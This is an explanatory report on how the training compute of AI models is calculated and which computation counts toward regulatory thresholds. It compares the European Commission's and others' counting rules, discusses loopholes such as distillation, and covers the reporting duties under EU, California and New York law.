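# Counting and reporting the compute used to train AI models

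## What training compute is and how it is calculated

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to make an artificial intelligence model. A model is a very large mathematical function whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During a training run, chips feed the model trillions of tokens, compare its prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjust the parameters to make later predictions slightly more accurate. These steps consist of additions and multiplications on numbers with a fractional part. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total for a large run can exceed 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros). A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. An Nvidia H100, a common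 AI training chip of the mid-2020s, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 320 years to perform 10^25 FLOP.

Lawmakers who want to single out the most powerful models can use training compute, because a developer can calculate it from the planned model size and amount of data before there is a finished model to test. Training compute also tracks cost, since it grows with the number of chips and the time they run, and it roughly tracks capability. *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, argued for compute as "a legible lever" for regulation because capabilities and risks are hard to assess in advance. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for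 general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples into one figure that companies can estimate fairly easily, but concede that it is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. The *Issue Brief* on the subject from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, treats compute as a stand-in until more direct tests of capability mature.

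A threshold of this kind only works if different companies count in the same way. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found no generally accepted standard for compute accounting comparable to the rules firms share for financial accounting. Developers estimate their training compute because chips don't provide a reliable count. *Please Report Your Compute* tested profilers, programs that log what a chip does as it runs, and found that they sometimes overcount and sometimes undercount.

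### The two formulas

An annex to the Commission's guidelines contains two methods of estimating. The hardware method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation, meaning the share of that peak speed the run achieves. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. *Estimation*, a methods page from the research institute Epoch AI, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. If the number of chips changes partway through, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

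The annex applies the method to Model H, a language model with a billion parameters. Its developer disclosed 370,000 hours of H100 time, or 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds, which is used in place of N × L. Multiplying by 989 trillion FLOP/s and by a utilisation of 50% gives about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP (the annex prints 6.5 × 10^23). The Commission assumed the 50% figure. At 30%, which is equally typical, the result is 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP.

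The architecture method ignores the chips and counts the operations that the model itself requires. For a dense transformer it reduces to

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A transformer is the network design behind almost all current language models, and "dense" means that every parameter takes part in processing every token.

The 6 is the number of operations performed per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, the chip multiplies an incoming value by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations. In the backward pass, which works out how to correct the prediction, the chip performs two more multiply-and-add pairs, or four operations. One pair calculates how the parameter should change, and the other passes the error signal back to the previous layer of the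 network. Many chips carry out a multiplication and an addition as a single fused instruction, so the count depends on a convention. Epoch AI counts the fused instruction as two FLOP, in line with how manufacturers state the speed of their chips. A developer who counted it as one would report half the total.

Model A in the annex has 3.8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can choose, because this method requires no assumption about utilisation. The Frontier Model Forum also considers the formula more precise, but accepts chip time as a valid alternative that is useful for an initial check of which models are near a threshold.

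The formula leaves out most of the work of attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to the ones before it. That work grows with the length of the passage, so the omission matters more as training passages get longer. A footnote in the annex permits the formula when the parameter count is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the passage. Any model likely to be regulated exceeds that threshold many thousands of times over, so the wording looks like a mistake. The 2020 scaling-law paper that the annex cites for the formula instead compares passage length with the model's width, the count of numbers that represent each token inside the network. Widths are in the thousands, while parameter counts are in the billions. For a dense model with a width of 8,000, the formula misses about 4% of the work on passages of 4,000 tokens and about half on passages of 100,000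 tokens.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design instead of a dense one. The network contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. The model therefore has two parameter counts, the total and the number used for each token, and 6 × P × D gives very different results depending on which is used for P.

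DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is old by now but unusually well documented. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and the company pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training is the long main stage in which a model learns to predict text. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if only the active parameters are counted and 6.0 × 10^25 if all of them are, and the threshold in the AI Act lies between these two figures.

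The lower figure is correct because FLOP are operations that a chip carries out, and a parameter that sits idle while a token passes through adds none. Epoch AI's method counts only the active experts, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the parameter term as active parameters. The annex describes P as the total number of parameters, but it offers that formula only for dense models, where the total and active counts are the same. For other models, the annex gives a more general rule, the number of passes multiplied by the operations in each pass, which also counts only active parameters.

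DeepSeek's engineers have published a more detailed count. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token on passages of 4,096 tokens, compared with the 222 billion given by six times 37 billion. Attention probably accounts for most of the difference.

Chip time can be used as an independent check to decide between the candidate totals. The technical report records 2.664 million hours of pre-training on Nvidia H800 chips. Zhao and colleagues describe the H800 as similar to the H100, apart from slower links between chips and weaker performance in a high-precision format that matters little for AI training. At the H100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, those hours could yield at most 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing each candidate total by this maximum gives the utilisation it implies.

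| Calculation for DeepSeek-V3's pre-training | Total FLOP | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 | 35% |
| 250 billion FLOP per token × 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^24 | 39% |
| 6 × 671 billion total parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens | 6.0 × 10^25 | 628% |

The last figure can't be right, because no chip can run at six times its peak speed. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which these chips handle twice as fast, but accounting for that only lowers the figure to 314%, which is still above the maximum of 100%.

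### Reinforcement learning

Until about September 2024, pre-training most language models took around 100 times as much compute as refining them afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model writes its own answers to problems, a program scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more likely. Reinforcement learning's share of compute may keep growing. Shen and colleagues trained small models on chess to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For their model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total amount of compute grew.

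Generating an answer needs only one forward pass per new token, as long as the chip keeps its earlier results in memory. This takes about 2PD operations, where D is now the number of tokens in the answers. Updating the model on those answers needs a forward and a backward pass, which takes about 6PD. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds the two to get 8PD for answers that the model generates and is then trained on. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) uses the same split but notes that D is slightly larger for the update, which processes the problem text as well as the answer.

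Not every paper counts both parts. *Planner-R1* (2025) counts only the updates, because its training software reports utilisation only for that step. Its total also leaves out a forward pass that many recipes run to measure how far the model has drifted from an earlier copy of itself, which would add at most another 2PD.

If a model learns from every answer it generates, counting only the updates understates the total compute by a quarter. The shortfall grows when developers discard answers. If a model generates four answers for every one used in an update, generation takes 8PD for each 6PD of updating, and counting only the updates misses more than half the total. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by adding twice the parameters times the tokens sampled to six times the parameters times the tokens used in updates. This convention is safer, especially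 for hard problems, where the paper observes that a model can use enormous amounts of sampling compute without producing one correct answer to learn from.

Chip time is a poor guide to the FLOP used when a model generates text. The model writes token by token, and the chip spends most of its time fetching parameters and stored results from memory. Zhao and colleagues explain that memory speed, not arithmetic speed, then limits how fast the model generates text. A developer who applies a utilisation figure from pre-training to the hours spent generating answers will probably overstate the FLOP by a wide margin.

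### Numeric precision

Computers can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. A compute count could weight operations by their precision, but the Forum, the Commission and Epoch AI all chose to count every operation equally. The Forum's reason is that the number of operations is the main driver of capability, even if the workload behind each one differs. The Commission gives no reason, although equal counting fits its wish for a number that companies can work out easily.

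A 2023 proposal on an internet forum was to weight operations by number format instead. It defined a "standard FLOP" with these weights for multiplications: 0.7 for 4-bit, 1.0 for 8-bit, 1.2 for 16-bit, 1.3 for 32-bit and 1.33 for 64-bit. The rationale was that a higher-precision operation contributes somewhat more to the finished model, so a plain count understates the compute of high-precision runs and overstates that of low-precision ones. The weights were open to negotiation, ideally based on training runs that differ only in number format.

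DeepSeek's engineers trained test models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters in both 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues report that using 8 bits caused a relative loss of accuracy below 0.25%, which they credit partly to keeping the running sums at higher precision. This suggests that an 8-bit operation is worth nearly as much as a 16-bit one, so counting operations equally looks right, at least down to 8 bits. Weighting them by format would make little difference anyway, because the proposed weights span less than a factor of two. It would also require a separate tally for each format in a run that mixes them, as DeepSeek's did.

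Although operations count equally in every number format, the format still matters to the hardware method because the peak speed, H, depends on it. For DeepSeek-V3's 2.664 million hours, at the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumed for Model H, the method gives 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP with the 16-bit peak speed and 9.5 × 10^24 with the 8-bit peak. The true figure is under 4 × 10^24. Utilisation is relative to a particular peak speed, so a developer who measures it against one of these peaks and multiplies by the other will be out by a factor of two.

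### Permitted error

The Forum accepts any set of approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Its examples involve small components that the simple formula leaves out, such as the embedding step that turns tokens into numbers, or the router in a mixture-of-experts model. The Commission allows a wider margin, letting a provider (the Act's term for the company responsible for a model) use any method that it judges accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. The provider must write down its method, its assumptions and the uncertainty.

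The Forum's 5% tolerance is smaller than the Commission's 30% partly because they cover different things. The Forum's tolerance limits the shortcuts a developer may take in a calculation. The Commission's has to cover everything a company might not know, including how much training remains when it makes the estimate. For DeepSeek-V3, the simple formula with active parameters gives a result 11% below the engineers' own per-token count, which is outside the Forum's tolerance but within the Commission's.

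A company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP is within the 30% margin even if the true value is 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. Any report between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP is compatible with a true value on either side of the threshold. The guidelines do not direct a company in that band to report the high end of its range. A wrong guess about utilisation can also put a total outside the margin. A total that assumes 50% utilisation is off by more than 30% if the chips achieved less than 35%.

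### Estimates from outside

Many developers publish none of these inputs, and most public compute figures for their models come from Epoch AI. The institute counts operations if it knows the number of parameters and tokens. When it knows the chips and the duration instead, it uses the hardware method and assumes a utilisation based on comparable runs. Often it has only a range for an input. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI's 10th and 90th percentile estimates of the cluster size were 40,000 and 100,000 H100s, so cluster size alone makes the compute estimate uncertain by a factor of 2.5.

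When even that much is missing, Epoch AI estimates training compute from scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests with published results. For each benchmark, its researchers plot the scores of models with known training compute and fit an S-shaped curve. They use the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the score of the model being estimated, then take the median across benchmarks. To check the method, they held out models with known compute and estimated their compute from their scores. Epoch AI reports that these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It does not use the method for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, because the extra compute they use when answering raises their scores.

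Each entry in the database has a confidence label that corresponds to a 90% interval: within a factor of 3 for "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, was trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and labels the estimate "speculative". Its researchers reasoned from the probable size of an earlier, smaller Anthropic model and thought a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 likely. Taken literally, though, the label puts the lower bound at about 5 × 10^24, below the European threshold. Such estimates are useful for following trends across hundreds of models, and a regulator could use one as grounds for questioning a company, but they cannot show whether a particular model is above or below a threshold.

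OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Working from outside the company, Epoch AI concluded that the model's final training run very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5's, although it could not give exact numbers for either. It relied on circumstantial evidence that new reinforcement-learning methods gave better returns than more pre-training, and that OpenAI was short of the time and experimental compute needed to apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also noted that a larger model may have written some of the training text for a smaller one. In that case, even with better data, it would be unclear whether the compute that went into the larger model belongs in the smaller one's total.

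## Which computation belongs in the total

The formulas give a figure for any piece of computation, but a developer must decide which pieces to add up. Besides the main training run, a developer may generate some of its own training text, try versions it later abandons, and test the result for dangerous abilities. It may also use distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Four published rules treat this additional work differently, so the same project can be below the EU's threshold under one rule and at more than three times the threshold under another.

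### Four rules and their reasons

The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Measuring Training Compute* has the narrowest rule. It excludes recomputation, in which chips repeat part of the forward pass instead of storing its results, because this saves memory without making the model more capable. It also excludes discarded versions and branches because the final model does not explicitly contain information from them. Models are counted separately unless the developer trained them together at least in part, so a chat model and a separate safety filter count as two models even if every user's message passes through both. The brief does not mention distillation or synthetic data, which is training data generated by a model.

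The European Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. It derives this rule from Recital 111, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, which counts towards cumulative training compute any activity meant to make a model more capable before its release. The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. If a provider generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, since it needed them all to find those 10. If it merges the parameters of several models, it adds the compute that went into each.

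The Commission allows providers to leave out evaluations, which only diagnose the model, and failed experiments, which contribute only through what people learn from them. Providers may also leave out the computation used to generate synthetic data that anyone can access, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. They may also omit recomputation and the training of teacher models and auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first formal requests went out on 24 August.

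*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that developers should count all the compute they use upstream of the final system, including multiplications by zero that the result did not strictly need. A narrower rule would let developers understate the compute behind a model. The paper exempts existing open resources, because their records are often poor and they give every developer the same starting point at no effort. It also exempts work done only to reduce risks to society, so that the rule does not discourage such work.

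In the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines training compute as the total for a "compute causal graph", the set of computations whose results, had they been different, could have changed a model's output. If another AI model produced some of the training data, the graph also includes that model's training, and it extends back until it reaches a point where a human significantly changed the input. Trials that people discard on their own judgment do not count. Aguirre intends this total as the "ground truth" that practical estimates should approximate.

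Both broad rules are connected to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Schreier works there, and the institute published Aguirre's essay. The Forum's members are among the companies whose models the thresholds are meant to cover.

### An invented project

Suppose a company trains a large teacher, uses it to write private training data, and then trains a smaller student for release. The figures below are invented and are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP appears as 10.

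| Computation | Amount | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Private synthetic data | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recomputation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Abandoned branches | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Teacher training | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Safety tests | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
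| **Total** | **35.5** | **8** | **11** | **35** | **32** |

Only the Forum's total is below the threshold. The Forum does not address synthetic data, and the table does not count generating it as part of training. If it is counted, the Forum's total is also 11. The teacher's training is excluded because the company never trained the two models jointly.

The other columns also depend on choices about what to assume. The Commission's column requires that the abandoned branches contributed nothing except lessons for the staff. The column for Casper and colleagues requires that the safety tests had no purpose besides reducing risk. Aguirre's column requires that people decided which branches to drop and that nobody used the test results to change the model. Recomputation counts in Aguirre's column because its results feed into the parameter updates, so a different result would have produced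 a different model.

The easiest disagreement to settle is over recomputation, which should be left out of the total. A developer that repeats the whole forward pass performs about 8PD operations instead of 6PD, a third more, and ends up with the same model. If the repeats counted, a company with less memory per chip would report a higher total than a rival with an identical model. Casper and colleagues argue that excluding repeats invites gaming, but it is hard to see how, because a developer cannot replace useful training with repeats of calculations it has already done. Excluding them does make auditing harder, because chip logs record every operation and a developer who works from chip time has to subtract the repeats.

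### Teacher models

In the invented project, training the teacher took more compute than everything else combined. If that training does not count, a company can use most of its compute to train a model it never releases, then sell a student that stays under the threshold. Casper and colleagues call this the "distillation loophole". Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained partly on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the cost of R1.

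The same example shows how adding models' totals can count compute twice. DeepSeek built R1 on the base version of V3, so R1's total already includes V3's pre-training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts R1's post-training at about 20% of its compute. With the shared pre-training at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, R1's total would be about 4.1 × 10^24. Adding the two models' totals gives 7.4 × 10^24, but this counts the pre-training twice, and the two models together took only about 4.1 × 10^24. Aguirre's graph avoids the error because each computation appears in it once.

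Each student model's total would also include its teacher's compute. That would inflate an industry-wide sum, but a threshold applies to one model at a time, so there is no need to add the students' totals together.

Deciding how much of the teacher's compute to count in a student's total is harder. If all of it counted, a company that fine-tunes a small model on a few thousand of the teacher's answers would add the same 20 units as one that trains a model on trillions of tokens of the teacher's output, although the first student probably gained far less. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to estimate how much an auxiliary model improves another model from the auxiliary model's training compute. Adding the full amount makes the total a worse guide to the student's capability, especially for small students.

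The total can also depend on who owns the teacher model. A developer that pays to query a rival's model usually doesn't know how much compute went into training it. Casper and colleagues count compute from a developer's own activities, purchases and partnerships, and accept estimates where precise figures are unavailable. On a natural reading, that covers the purchased queries but not the rival's training run. The invented project would then total 15 instead of 35, even though the data and the student are the same. A freely downloadable teacher would have the same effect, because open resources are exempt. Under Aguirre's definition, the total stays at 32 whoever owns the teacher, but the developer may not have the records to calculate it.

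Counting a teacher model's training compute is therefore practical when a company trained the teacher itself, which is also when the loophole is easiest to use. But a rule limited to that case would still give companies a reason to buy a teacher's outputs instead of producing their own.

### The Commission's draft and final text

Casper and colleagues compared their principles with an earlier draft of the guidelines, which they read as counting the compute used to train teacher models. That draft, the EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025), does not mention teachers or distillation. It counts activities "directly feeding into the training of the model", with synthetic data generation as the example, and one could argue that this includes training a teacher. But it also excludes activities that precede the student's large pre-training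 run, such as research and small test runs, and a company would normally have trained the teacher by then. The draft therefore supports either reading about equally well.

The final text of July 2025 removed the ambiguity by excluding the training of "parent" models in distillation. The annex gives no reason for this, and neither does Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions that notes the new list of exclusions. The Commission does not cite the difficulty of attributing a teacher's compute, but this is a plausible motive because the Joint Research Centre's pool of experts, which produced the study by Erben and colleagues, also advised on the guidelines.

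DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) gave a different interpretation of the final text, advising that developers of distilled models must take the original model's FLOP into account. That is hard to reconcile with the annex, but a separate passage on a model's lifecycle could lead to a similar outcome. In that passage, the Commission treats whatever a provider develops from its own large pre-training run as the same model, and mentions distillation among the techniques that make the boundary between models less clear. A company that distils its own regulated model into a smaller one may therefore still have a regulated model, whatever the student's separate count would be. The passage is less helpful for the invented project, because its student had its own large pre-training run and so arguably began a new lifecycle.

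### Synthetic data

The Commission had little choice about including synthetic data generation, since recital 111 names it. Erben and colleagues would mostly leave it out, because they count only computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, meets the second condition. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, about 500 times as much as training on that move. The resulting positions would have been much less useful to another model, because they reflected how the program played at the time. Ordinary synthetic text meets neither condition, since a developer can store it and train other models on it later. Under this test, the invented project's total falls to 8. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the recital supports the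 opposite conclusion.

Distillation is hard to classify under the study's distinction. The study counts the computation a teacher model uses to produce "soft labels", its probabilities for each possible answer, on the grounds that these labels are specific to the model being trained. But a developer could often compute soft labels for a fixed set of texts once, store them, and use them to train several student models. The study lists distillation as an open problem.

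They also object that the compute behind a sample depends on how many others the developer rejected. A company may keep the best of 10 answers or the best of 100. The Commission's instruction to count everything generated deals with this when a provider made the data itself and kept logs, but it works less well for data from outside. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a collection of answers and ratings whose creators used 17 models, many of them closed, with undisclosed compute use.

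The Commission's exemption for public data creates a loophole. If the company in the invented project published its synthetic data, its total would drop from 11 to 8, which is below the threshold. The Commission's reason for the exemption, that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public text, does not apply to a company that generated the data and knows which text it is. Casper and colleagues anticipated a similar trick with open resources and suggested that regulators still count anything the developer released shortly before the project began, for instance within the previous six months. The annex has no such provision.

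Without some exemption for public data, though, a count could become impossible. Much recent text on the web comes from AI models, and Aguirre's definition, taken literally, would add the training compute of every model whose text had reached the training data without significant human changes. Excluding text that people have significantly changed can also remove much of the total. If staff rewrote the teacher's text heavily enough, the project would no longer count the 3 units for synthetic data or the 20 for training the teacher, and its total would fall from 32 to 9. Aguirre does not say how large a change must be to count as significant.

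### Discarded work that taught the staff something

Suppose the three abandoned units were trial runs, each on a different mixture of data. The staff compared the results, chose the best mixture, and trained the final model from scratch. The final model contains no parameters from the trials, but it is better because of them.

Casper and colleagues count the trials, since leaving them out would hide a substantial part of the project. The other three rules exclude them, as do Erben and colleagues, who compare such experiments to published research, which improves later models without belonging to any one of them. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, because a lesson about data mixtures may help a company's next five models, and there is no obvious way to divide the experiments' compute among them. Casper and colleagues concede that basic research is a grey area for the same reason.

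The Commission exempts compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans". This exclusion is easiest to apply when a person learns from the trial runs, but many developers use software that launches the runs, compares the scores and picks the settings automatically. No human need learn anything from such a search, so the Commission's general rule would seem to count the trials, just as it counts all 100 samples from which 10 are chosen. The EU AI Office's draft explicitly excluded the tuning of such settings, but the final annex does not mention it.

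Aguirre's definition is sensitive in the same way. If a program rather than a person had dropped the branches, the total would have been 35 instead of 32. A company could keep the lower total by having an employee make the final selection, without changing the model.

### Safety training that also raises capability

Developers often train a model on people's preferences between pairs of answers, which can teach it both to refuse criminal requests and to follow instructions better. Casper and colleagues would leave this training out of the total only if it reduced risk without making the model more capable, and the developer would have to justify that claim in a form others could audit. Fine-tuning that only taught refusals would qualify, but most preference training probably would not.

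The Commission would apparently count even the refusal training. Recital 111 covers activities meant to enhance capabilities, and refusal training isn't one of them, but under the annex providers are to include any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Evaluations are exempt only if they are purely diagnostic. If the company in the invented project trained its model on transcripts from the safety tests, the 0.5 units used for the tests would probably count too.

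Erben and colleagues advise against exempting any technique because of its purpose, since safety and capability are often hard to separate and safety techniques can themselves add capability. Their figures also suggest that counting these techniques would add little to the total. They estimate that preference training for Tülu 405B, an openly documented language model, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model. The preference training raised the average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2. At that scale, a developer could include all of its preference training without changing the second significant figure of the total.

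## Who must report, and how reports could be checked

A developer that has totaled its training compute must work out whether any law applies. The European Union, California and New York have enacted compute thresholds, and the United States had a federal one from October 2023 to January 2025. All of them rely on the developer's own count.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Compute threshold | Cost or revenue test | What counts | What developers report |
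|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | 10^23 FLOP, as an indicator | None | Compute that directly updates the parameters, including fine-tuning | Technical documentation, if the authorities ask |
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | In force | 10^25 FLOP | None | All stages, including fine-tuning and private synthetic data, but not a teacher's training | Compute total, method, serious incidents |
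| US Executive Order 14110 and proposed Commerce Department rule | Order rescinded January 2025; rule never adopted | 10^26 FLOP | None | The order had no counting rule | Training plans and large clusters |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 FLOP, or 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Training cost above $100 million | Fine-tuning had its own threshold | Compliance statements, safety incidents |
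| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Original training plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | As in California | Disclosures, risk documents, incidents within 72 hours |

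The 10^23 figure comes from the European Commission's guidelines, not from the Act. Training compute above it indicates that a model is general-purpose if the model can also generate language, or images or video from text. The indicator can be wrong in either direction. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even at 10^24 FLOP. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a language model, counts 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP but still classifies the model as general-purpose.

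Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues note that companies also had to report the existence and location of any cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP/s, or roughly 100,000 H100s. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalised the rule when President Trump rescinded the order. Casper and colleagues mention another bureau rule, since rescinded, that sought to control exports of the parameters of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

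To be covered by SB 1047, a model had to meet both the main compute threshold and a cost test. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes the cost test as a training cost above $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". New York's original act had the same two tests, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), but the amendments replaced them with California's definition of a covered model. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) summarises that definition, which includes later fine-tuning but has no rule for distillation.

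The laws enacted in California and New York no longer use cost as a test. They cover models based on training compute and place heavier duties on developers with high revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the threshold in both states at gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is easy to check because companies already keep accounts of it. But a well-funded start-up with few sales could train a model above 10^26 FLOP and avoid the heavier duties.

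Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one enough to trigger a requirement, because a developer can reduce cost by using more compute, or the reverse. For example, generating data with a model takes a lot of compute but is cheaper than paying people to write it, which takes none. Requiring a model to exceed both thresholds, as SB 1047 did, makes this trade-off easier to exploit, because the developer needs to stay under only one.

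The AI Act is the only law now in force that requires developers to report their total training compute to a regulator. The California Legislature (2025) describes SB 53 as requiring safety frameworks, transparency reports and reports of critical safety incidents. That list does not include a compute figure. New York will require developers to disclose incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended RAISE Act also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might use that power to specify a counting method.

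### The EU procedure

The Commission expects providers to estimate cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run starts, because they have to allocate chips in advance. A provider whose estimate reaches the threshold of 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep tracking compute throughout the model's life, since further training can take the total past the threshold.

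In the notification, the provider gives the total compute to two significant figures and describes how it estimated that total, including any approximations. The permitted error of 30% is too large to justify that much precision.

The two weeks start when the provider knows that the model will cross the threshold, which is hard to date. Erben and colleagues compare six possible moments, from infrastructure planning 3–12 months before training to the end of the run. They recommend the moment when the developer commits resources to pre-training. By then the developer has settled the configuration and reserved the chips, but has not yet used most of the compute.

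The study gives inconsistent timings for this point. One table puts it between a few days and two weeks before training, while the summary recommends a first notification three to four weeks before. The difference matters because a company that commits its chips three days before training starts could notify on time but after more than a week of training. The study also proposes a fuller submission when training ends and another when the model is final. Developers that train a model continuously have no single starting date, so the study suggests that they notify when they commit to a programme they project will exceed the threshold.

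A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk in its notification by showing that the model does not match the most advanced models, using evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission considers how far the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and its standard for "most advanced" rises as other models improve. It does not accept safety measures as an argument, because the underlying risk would remain. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the provider succeeds, it must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

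Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models and require a provider to withdraw one from the market. If a provider fails to notify the Commission about a model, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider for not notifying. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

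### When a modified model has a new provider

Many companies start from another developer's model instead of training one from scratch. The Commission treats a company that does this, called a downstream modifier, as the provider of the modified model only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator for such a change is whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a relative measure because the same change takes more compute on a large model than on a small one.

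If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is instead one third of a fixed threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not. A modifier that becomes a provider normally has to document only its own changes and the data behind them. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the additional duties.

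A report from the information company Thomson Reuters in August 2026 is a useful test of the rule. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe how they built Thomson-1.0-Large from Qwen3.5-397B, a model whose parameters the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. They applied the Commission's hardware method to each stage:

| Stage | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 2.5 × 10^23 |
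| Training on preferences between answers | 5.4 × 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| Judge models that scored answers | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| **Total** | **4.6 × 10^23** |

The total excludes the compute Alibaba used to train Qwen3.5, so it covers only the modification. The one-third test needs that figure, but it also needs the compute used to train the original model, which Chen and colleagues do not give.

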